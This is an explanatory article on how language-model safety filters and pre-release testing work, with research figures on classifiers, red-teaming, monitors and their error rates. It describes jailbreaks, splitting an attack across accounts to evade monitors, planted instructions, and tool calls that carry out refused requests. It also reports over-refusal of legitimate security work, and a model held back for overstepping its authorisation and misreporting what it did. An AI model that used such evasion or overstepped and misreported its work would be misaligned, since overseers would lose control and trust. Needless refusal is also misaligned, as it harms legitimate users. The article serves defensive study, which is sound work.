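# Safety filters and pre-release testing as safeguards for language models

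## What are safety filters and pre-release tests, and when does each act?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers use two main safeguards to try to keep these models from doing harm. Safety filters act on users' requests and the model's replies, and stop the harmful ones. Pre-release testing is everything a developer does to examine a model before release, to decide whether to release it and in what form.

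The harms in question vary. One is misuse, as when a person asks for a convincing email to trick strangers out of their bank details. Another is a harmful reply in ordinary use, with no harm intended, such as a confident but wrong answer about whether an elderly parent with kidney disease can safely take a blood thinner. A third is unequal performance, where a model serves some people worse than others, for example by giving a sound answer to a medical question in English and a muddled one in Swahili.

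Developers have put much of their effort into severe misuse, and their vocabulary reflects this. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes how its member companies protect their most capable models. The paper covers weapons information, cyberattacks and models that act dangerously on their own, but not wrong medical advice or poor performance in Swahili.

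### Weights, services and downloads

Training a language model produces a very large collection of numbers, the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, in which each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. Nobody writes the weights by hand. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the output is wrong. The model's abilities and tendencies come from these weights, so it has no line of code for declining requests about bombs, for example.

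Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the resulting files, called weights, and enough computing power can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users can reach the model only through a website, an app, or a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send requests. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify the weights.

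Some closed services offer partial access by letting customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models. For safety, the important point is that nobody can recall weights after publication, as Bengio and colleagues stress. A hosting site can take down its copy, but it cannot remove the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

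The model is only one part of the system a user deals with. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and software that processes content on its way in and out.

### One request through a closed service

When someone types a question into a chatbot that runs on a closed model, the request goes to the developer's servers. There, a classifier, which is a separate model or component that scores text for harm, may check the request before the model receives it. If the score passes a threshold, the service blocks the request. In Google's cloud service for businesses using its Gemini models, the user of the service then gets a reason for the block but no reply, because the model never received the prompt.

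If the request passes, the model starts to write, one fragment of text at a time, and its refusal training takes effect. During development, the developer showed the model examples of requests it should decline, with suitable refusals, and rewarded the responses that human raters or other AI systems preferred. A model trained this way will usually decline a plainly harmful request on its own.

A refusal written by the model is ordinary text, so it is easy to mistake for another kind of reply. According to Google's documentation for image generation, a model that refuses usually writes a sentence saying that it can't generate unsafe images, and Google records the reply as having ended normally. If a classifier blocks the prompt instead, the service reports a block and gives a reason. A company that counted only the reported blocks would miss every refusal by the model.

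After the model replies, an output check runs, in which a classifier reads the reply, often together with the request. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes this kind of check in the Azure OpenAI service, where classification models run alongside the main model and examine both the prompt and the completed text, except with audio models such as Whisper. The output check can catch harm that the input check misses, because a harmless-looking request can draw out a harmful reply, and the reply gives the classifier more information. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the same classifier can judge a prompt safe and then correctly flag the exchange once it also has the reply.

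If the output check finds nothing, the reply reaches the user. Otherwise, the system usually blocks the reply, but the Frontier Model Forum also lists modifying it, ending the session, sending the exchange to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting the police.

Not every closed service runs all of these checks. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes some filters that a business customer can turn off and others that it cannot. The filters that always run look mainly for child sexual abuse material and, in replies, sensitive personal information. The adjustable filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. A business that keeps the default settings with these models relies almost entirely on the model's training in those four categories.

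### Where the two kinds of filter live

"Safety filter" thus refers to two different things. The effects of refusal training are stored in the model's weights and go wherever the weights go. A classifier is separate software around the model, which the operator of a service can adjust, replace or remove without changing the weights. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) calls such classifiers "wrapper-level filters" and gives ease of updating as one of their main attractions.

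Some classifiers are more closely tied to the model than the word "wrapper" suggests. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier that monitors the model's internal activity as it generates text, while other classifiers examine the text itself. The probe is still a separate component, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model.

People use the label "model-level" loosely for both refusal training and a developer's classifiers, but strictly it fits only refusal training. Developers bundle their classifiers with access to the model, so it is natural to speak of them as the model's own. Google, for example, describes its surrounding filters as those "of the Gemini text generation models", on the same page that explains that they don't directly influence the model's behaviour. The statement that a model "has safety filters" can therefore refer to either kind.

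A person who downloads a model's open weights gets its refusal training but not the classifiers that the developer runs on its own service. They can add a classifier (Meta publishes Llama Guard for this purpose), but nobody can make them. They can also remove the refusals with further training.

Closed services have their own weak point, the jailbreak, which is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safety filters. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. Jailbreaks are the main reason developers stack filters instead of choosing the best one. If a prompt gets the model to drop its refusals, the harmful reply still has to get past the output check. Bengio and colleagues call this approach defence-in-depth and compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection, where no single measure is fully effective but the combination cuts the risk substantially.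 The comparison holds only to the extent that the layers fail independently, because a second filter adds no protection against a prompt that defeats both.

### One model through release

Developers apply the filters at different stages. They first collect and clean training data. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. Next is post-training, which includes refusal training. Developers add classifiers last, when they combine the model with other software into a finished system.

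Testing runs alongside much of this work, since developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results satisfy them. Several kinds of test matter for the release decision:

- A capability evaluation measures what the model can do at its best, for example whether it could give real help with a cyberattack, and testers usually run it with the safety filters switched off.
- A safeguard test measures how well the filters hold when they are switched on.
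- Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt, by people or by programs, to make a system fail so that the developer can fix the failures.

Red-teaming overlaps with capability evaluations and safeguard tests because the term describes how a test is done more than what it measures. A red team that hunts for jailbreaks, for example, is carrying out a safeguard test. Developers switch the filters off in a capability evaluation because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and they need to know this in case the refusals fail.

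Developers usually evaluate a model's capabilities before testing its safeguards. In the two-stage process described by the Frontier Model Forum, the developer first assesses whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that could enable severe harm. If it has, the developer applies protective measures, tests them, and considers whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that stays below the threshold doesn't trigger the second stage. The capability evaluation is therefore the more consequential of the two, since understating the model's ability can also lead the developer to skip the safeguard test.

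Developers test models using their own staff, specialist outside firms and selected academics, and some pay rewards to members of the public who find weaknesses. The decision to release a model normally stays inside the company that wants to sell it. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

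A developer may release a model in stages, starting with a few closely supervised outside partners, then adding verified business customers and later the general public. Often the company's own employees use the model for practical work before any of these groups. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages: research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment and external deployment. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review to move on.

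Monitoring continues after testing because tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case. During limited internal use of a model designed for long-running tasks, the company saw failures of a kind that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

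### When each one acts

A safety filter acts on one exchange at a time, for as long as whoever serves the model keeps the filter in place. It works on real users' requests, including ones the developer didn't anticipate. Some classifiers also consider the earlier conversation or the user's past behaviour, but they still decide how to handle the current user at that moment.

A pre-release test examines a sample of a model's behaviour. Testers ask a chosen set of questions, or spend some hours attacking the model, and draw conclusions about millions of future conversations. Finding a serious flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone retrains the model, adds a classifier, narrows the launch or calls it off.

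In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on keeping to what it was authorised to do and on telling users what it had done, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Any harm prevented was prevented by that decision, since releasing the model despite the same findings would have exposed users to the behaviour that worried the company.

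When a filter misses a harmful request, the damage starts with one exchange, though it can grow quickly if the user has found a jailbreak and shares it. When a developer releases a model that it should have held back, the error is present in every conversation until somebody notices. If the model is closed, the developer can then pause access, retrain the model or tighten a classifier. The developer can also publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but it can't make anyone switch, and the original stays in circulation.

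## How do safety filters decide what to block, and how often are they right?

A developer can change a classifier's threshold at any time. Refusal training has no such setting, so a developer who finds the model too strict or too lax usually has to train it again.

### Refusal training, step by step

The developer first pairs ordinary questions with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each token (a word or a piece of one) in these desired replies. For example, after a request for bomb-making instructions, "I" becomes more likely as the first token, and "can't" becomes more likely after "I". The algorithm does this by minimising the sum of −log p(token | prompt and reply so far) over all tokens in the desired replies, which shrinks as those probabilities approach 1.

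According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), making about 5% of the training examples refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The estimate comes from 2023 work and concerns toxic prompts in general, not jailbreaks.

Preference training usually comes next. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and the algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes this step for an 8-billion-parameter model called Apertus. For a harmless prompt, the preferred reply was a helpful answer and the rejected one was a needless refusal. Most harmful prompts produced no pair because the fine-tuned model never complied with them, which left no harmful reply to reject. The preference step therefore seems to have worked mainly on excess caution. The earlier instruction tuning had increased that caution while making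 attacks less successful.

OpenAI's reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI also trains these models on the text of its safety policies, so that they can work through the relevant rule before replying.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves its underlying ability to answer them in place, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. The model also learns to refuse when it sees cues that merely happened to accompany harm in the training examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls these cues refusal triggers, and they explain why a model may decline a harmless question that shares its phrasing with a harmful one. In that paper, adding a general collection of harmless prompts to the training data still left strong over-refusal, while adding harmless prompts built around the same triggers gave a much better balance between refusing harmful requests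 and answering harmless ones.

A model's refusals can also be fragile if they depend on only a few of its internal components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three small open-weight models, testing whether each could avoid this dependence, preserve general ability, and let developers correct refusals with small edits. No method did all three.

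Refusals depend heavily on wording. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests from public test sets in three wordings with the same intent. Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the requests in one wording and 340 in another. Karne drew eight replies to each prompt and counted it as answered if at least one complied, which is a demanding standard but a fair one, since a user can ask again. The model refused 344 requests in the first wording but answered them in another, and for 297 of these, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

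### Building a classifier

The quickest way to make a classifier is to give an ordinary language model a short instruction, such as "Answer yes or no: is this text harmful?" Running that model on every message is expensive, so developers with a lot of traffic usually train a dedicated classifier, starting with a written policy.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls its policy a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an extract on chemical weapons. The restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the permitted list, the classifier blocks far too much.

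The developer then needs labelled examples. Traditionally, people collected and labelled thousands of them by hand. Sharma and colleagues instead had a language model without refusal training write requests and replies, some that the policy allows and some that it prohibits. They filtered out accidental refusals, translated and paraphrased the examples to produce more, and added automatically generated jailbreak attempts and harmless queries from contractors. When the threat changes, Anthropic can edit the policy and generate a new training set.

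*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses a similar method to train a classifier that anyone can download. Its policy has 2,940 subcategories, and the training set contains about 1.26 million prompts, roughly a third of them harmful. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated a harmless counterpart on the same topic with the same vocabulary, such as questions about investigating fires to match questions about arson. They also spread 46 languages across the harmful and harmless prompts so that the classifier would not treat a language as a sign of harm.

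When a style of writing appears under only one label in the training data, a classifier learns to use the style as a shortcut for the label. In Karne's training experiments, the openly available classifier Qwen3Guard, with its threshold set to block 1% of ordinary harmless requests, initially caught 24% of the harmful requests that the protected model would answer. After training on harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 98% but also blocked 16% of harmless requests phrased in a similar way. When Karne added harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data, the classifier caught 89% and blocked 1.1% of those similarly phrased harmless requests.

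A trained filter outputs a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, the complete system could block at most 0.5 percentage points more of the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, than the model refused without classifiers.

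### Input, output and the whole exchange

An input classifier can block a request before the model uses any computing power on it, but it has to predict what the reply will contain. An output classifier scores the reply itself. Waiting for the complete reply would cause long delays, so Anthropic's output classifier estimates after every token how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and the service stops the reply as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. Because the service can't undo a stop, the later part of the classifier's training used the highest score so far instead of the current one.

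Each classifier checks only one side of the conversation, either the request or the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two classes of attack that got past Anthropic's pair for this reason. An exchange classifier removes much of this weakness by scoring the reply together with the request as the reply is generated.

Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation. Developers reduce this by running a simpler check first and sending only suspicious exchanges to the capable classifier. The first check can have a low threshold, because a false positive there leads to a second check and not a refusal. The first check that needs the least computation is a probe, which reuses numbers the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic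 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

In the system built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier that takes more compute to run. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Training averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not block a harmless reply.

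### Policies supplied at run time

Most trained classifiers learn their policy only from examples, so changing the policy means training them again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that instead receive the policy from the operator along with each piece of content, and return a verdict with their reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule against posts about cheating and use it the same day, without collecting any training examples.

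OpenAI developed the approach for internal use. A small, fast classifier picks out content on subjects such as biology or self-harm, and a reasoning model then reviews it. In some launches, this review has used up to 16% of total computing power. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than the reasoning model on complex risks.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully such models apply a long policy, using 1,000 conversations and asking each model to name exactly the rules a conversation had broken. When the rules were independent, with about 16 per policy, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got the whole list right in 38.6% of cases. That fell to 2.0% when exceptions and conditions were added, and to 0.2% when the rules were rewritten using invented concepts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much more capable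 general model, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% in the same three settings.

Exact matching is a strict standard, since a classifier that lists five of six broken rules fails it but would still block the conversation. It matters to an operator who wants to know why something was blocked, or who responds differently to different violations. Checking one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged, raised gpt-oss-safeguard's exact matches on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. So most of the difficulty lay in combining the rules, and an operator can reduce it by running many more checks.

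### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

The 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues covers two different systems, and its best-known numbers don't all belong to the same one.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from the lower end of that interval. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but only because a software error let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

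The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a system for chemical weapons only that needed less computing power, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. In an automated test with jailbreaks it had not encountered in training, this system blocked 95%, while the same model with refusal training alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals on a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this more practical system.

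By 2026 Anthropic was also using people to test later systems. Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight questions and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost relative to the older pair | Refusals on real traffic |
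|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system needs roughly a fortieth of the computing power of the single-exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own comparison the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer designs refused less than the final one.

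The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the ranking suggests. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. If it had been as vulnerable as the older pair, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of one or none. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which overstates the evidence for robustness because red-teamers build on what has worked. The tests also differed in the protected model and partly in the rewards. Specialists outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

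### How good are the open classifiers?

Companies that run their own models often rely on classifiers that anyone can download, usually called guard models. The published error rates of these classifiers vary widely from test to test.

On seven public test sets of prompts, the smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average and blocked 4.3% of harmless ones. Its developers report a better overall score than the other open classifiers they compared it with. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical questions, while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%.

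Karne's results look much worse, partly because they measure how well classifiers catch requests that the model would answer. This is a more useful measure, because blocking a request the model would have refused anyway adds nothing. With thresholds set to block 1% of ordinary harmless requests, and in the wording that Gemma answered most often, Llama Guard 3 caught 4% of the answered requests and gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the four open classifiers, caught 55%. All four caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused, from 1.1 times as large for gpt-oss-safeguard to 6.4 times for Llama Guard 3.

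These figures come from single English requests, and a classifier that also received the model's reply might do better. Still, a high hit rate on a standard set of harmful prompts can come mostly from flagging prompts the model would not have answered anyway.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. The reason is that harmful requests, at least of the severe kind, are rare, and a small percentage of an enormous number of harmless requests is still a lot. The share of blocked requests that really are harmful is:

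(hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The hit rate is the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The classifier blocks 95 harmful requests and misses 5. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so 95 of its roughly 5,095 blocks, or 1.9%, are correct.

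Lowering the threshold makes the classifier block more of everything, and raising it makes it block less. The rates in the other two rows are invented as well, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 2% | 1 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 5 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
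| High | 80% | 0.05% | 20 | about 500 | 14% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 15 more harmful requests but also blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 for each additional harmful request caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches four more and blocks another 15,000 harmless ones, or 3,750 for each. Whether that is worth it depends on the harm. A developer may well accept the extra blocking if the four requests could each help somebody build a biological weapon, but it would be absurd for rude jokes. Anthropic chose caution with Claude Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the model's filters at first moved users to a less capable model even for asking "What is protein?"

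The base rate depends on what the policy covers. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8% as a realistic share of malicious queries, based on collections of real chatbot conversations. At that rate, about 94% of the blocks made with the middle threshold would be correct. A filter for all unpleasant content can therefore have high precision, while a filter for weapons requests with the same error rates would produce almost only false alarms. For even half the blocks to be correct in the example with 100 harmful requests per million, a classifier that catches 95 of them would have to block fewer than one harmless request in 10,000.

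Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used real prompts to measure the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. They put Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, in front of a small Qwen language model. Without the filter, the language model answered 73.2% of 720 prompts labelled harmful and refused 1.2% of 250 harmless ones. With a filter threshold of 0.5, the combined system answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of the harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.765, it answered 4.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones.

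The harmless prompts came from a test set designed to look risky, so ordinary users would get far fewer refusals. For example, "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, and the filter blocked it at the lower threshold. Roughly 97% of the blocks at that threshold were correct because about three quarters of all the prompts were harmful, so that proportion would not carry over to real traffic.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a more elaborate arrangement, in which Jev blocked prompts with high scores, let those with low scores through, and checked the model's reply to those in between. With this arrangement, 5.6% of harmful prompts were answered and 4.0% of harmless ones were refused. The simple filter with a threshold of 0.765 refused the same share of harmless prompts and let fewer harmful ones through. Tuning all the thresholds together gave the elaborate version a small advantage, but this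 disappeared on prompts set aside for checking. Thresholds also transfer poorly to new data. One chosen to keep harmless refusals below 10% on one part of the data produced 14% on the rest.

### When do two layers multiply?

Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss 1% only if their misses are independent. In that case, out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first would let through 100 and the second would let through 10 of those.

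The second step assumes that the 100 requests the first filter missed are no harder for the second filter than any others. If the same features cause both filters to fail, the second might miss 60 of the 100, or all of them. The correct calculation multiplies the first filter's miss rate by the second filter's miss rate among the requests that the first one missed. That second rate equals the second filter's ordinary miss rate only if the two filters' errors are independent.

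Karne's data show that Gemma and Llama Guard 3 often fail on the same requests. In one of the three wordings, Gemma answered 71 of the 647 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 missed 23% of all 647. If the errors had been independent, about 16 requests would have got past both. Instead, Llama Guard missed 65% of the 71, or about 46 requests. The experiment involved no deliberate attack on the system. Karne attributes the overlap to the model and the classifiers both treating certain features of the wording as signs of harm, even though the intent stays the same when the wording changes.

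Adding more classifiers didn't help much. Karne tested 21 pairs, and in 15 of them both classifiers missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. A service that blocks a request whenever either of two classifiers flags it also gets the false positives of both, so a fair comparison has to hold the total false positive rate constant. At 1%, no pair used this way beat the best single classifier. All seven classifiers together let through 184 of the 344 requests whose answer depended on the wording, while the best one alone let through 153.

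Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining a probe with a separate classifier. On Anthropic's red-teaming data, the combination worked better than either alone, and the scores of the two agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. This seems to conflict with Karne, whose probes shared the blind spots of the text classifiers, but the settings differ a good deal. Karne's probes learned from 3,000 general prompts and scored only the request, while Anthropic's learned from a large set of exchanges about one narrow subject and followed the reply as the model wrote it. Anthropic's result also shows only that the errors overlap less, not that they are independent.

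Multiplying the layers' error rates is even less reliable when someone is attacking the system. Errors may be independent across a given collection of requests, but an attacker doesn't sample from that collection at random. They keep only the prompts that get through, which are exactly the ones on which the layers fail together. Red-teaming the complete system, as Anthropic did, measures those joint failures directly, at least for the attackers who took part.

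## Which harms can a safety filter not recognise?

A safety filter can't recognise harms that depend on facts missing from the text it examines, such as who is asking or what the same person has just asked from another account. Changing the filter's threshold or adding a second filter that scores the same text doesn't supply those facts.

### Who is asking, and why

A person defending a company's computers and a person writing malicious software may both need to know how such software survives a restart, and they can ask in the same words. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, and it accepts that many of the riskier tasks are routine work for security professionals. It says that whether these tasks are legitimate or harmful depends on who does them and under what authorisation. The request contains no reliable evidence of either, so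 Anthropic chose to block these tasks on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit them to people it could trust.

An impostor can claim to be authorised in the same words as a legitimate user. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how models respond to such claims, using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. All the requests were legitimate, because student teams in the competition defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) refused 12.2% of them. That figure includes vague answers and advice to consult a professional, so outright refusals were rarer. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest.

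The models refused 21.8% of requests that stated authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, where false ones are common. This is hard to call simply a mistake, since anyone could get past a filter that accepted the claim by making it. But the refusals hindered defenders, and heavily in the work that mattered most to them, with the models refusing 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack.

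Developers have since begun to settle the question by checking who the customer is. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. They submit details of their organisation, a description of their work and a declaration about their own security controls. OpenAI has extended a similar scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI says individuals need a paid plan and a hardware security key, and may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They must also pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

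Verified access excludes some legitimate users. Anthropic offers individuals only the lowest of its three levels, may reject organisations whose identity it can't confirm, and is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also requires participants, with some exceptions, to let it retain their data, and people review automated flags by default.

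An identity check also doesn't establish what the account holder will do, or who is using the account today. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a target's AI access keys, the codes that let software use an account, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Members of Anthropic's lowest verified level have until December 15, 2026 to stop using such keys. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse, and that it relies on them in combination with its other safeguards.

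### Harm in pieces

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using other software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into about thirty companies and government agencies and succeeded with a few. The group divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and hid their overall purpose from Claude, which did 80–90% of the work.

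Filters that score one conversation at a time have little to catch when an attack is split across separate accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack and ran it on difficult security exercises. A standard monitor, itself a language model, nearly always caught the attack when all the pieces were in one conversation, but it caught only about 20% when the same kind of work was spread over separate accounts. The attack still solved 37–40% of the exercises, although the model directing it could solve none of them alone.

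One remedy, described in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), is to keep a record of each user's past requests and replies and block the user once the record contains enough evidence of misuse. The paper notes that an attacker can get around this by switching accounts. Verified access also helps here, since having to prove an identity for each account makes new ones harder to open.

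Brown and colleagues tried another approach, a monitor that works across accounts. It groups each new conversation with similar ones from other users and adds up the weak signs of misuse in the group. When the total passes a threshold, a language model judges the group as a whole. They tested the monitor on attacks hidden in simulated traffic, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

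| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, stricter | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts, stricter | 85% | 4.30% |

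The cross-account monitor is better in every comparison, and it adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests. But an attack counts as "caught" if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, even if earlier ones had gone through. Even at its least strict setting, the monitor blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations, about thirty times the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's newest classifiers refused. Large services also have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. The monitor also reduces privacy, because the operator has to store and compare the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong.

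Much account-level review happens after a conversation, when a wrong guess doesn't interrupt it. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigators, but the number it missed is unknown.

### Harm in actions

An agent acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured commands to other software, for example to send an email or move money. A command to transfer 500 euros contains nothing that a filter trained on violent or hateful text would recognise. Whether the transfer is harmful depends on whose account receives the money and whether the user wanted it to go there.

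Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3 on two datasets. On a curated set of policy violations, it flagged 85% and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless items. The other set came from AgentDojo, a test in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of those instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of ordinary user tasks. Ray explains the lower detection rate by arguing that categories of harmful content carry over only partly to the rules an agent should follow.

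With only 35 planted instructions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%, still well below 85%. Ray also scored the bare instructions rather than live tool calls with their surrounding context, so a filter inside a working agent could do better or worse.

Refusal training has a similar gap. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models and found cases in all of them where the written reply refused a harmful request while the accompanying tool call carried it out. Even when prompts stressed safety, 219 such cases remained. Someone checking only the written replies would have counted these as successes for the filter. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat with tool use on 2,304 prompts and found that, in some settings, the model used tools to carry out as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

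*Behavior Beyond Text* also looked for a cause inside the models. In four of the five it studied, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat was weaker while the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, and in most of the reversed cases the model made no call. Something besides the weaker signal therefore seems to be involved.

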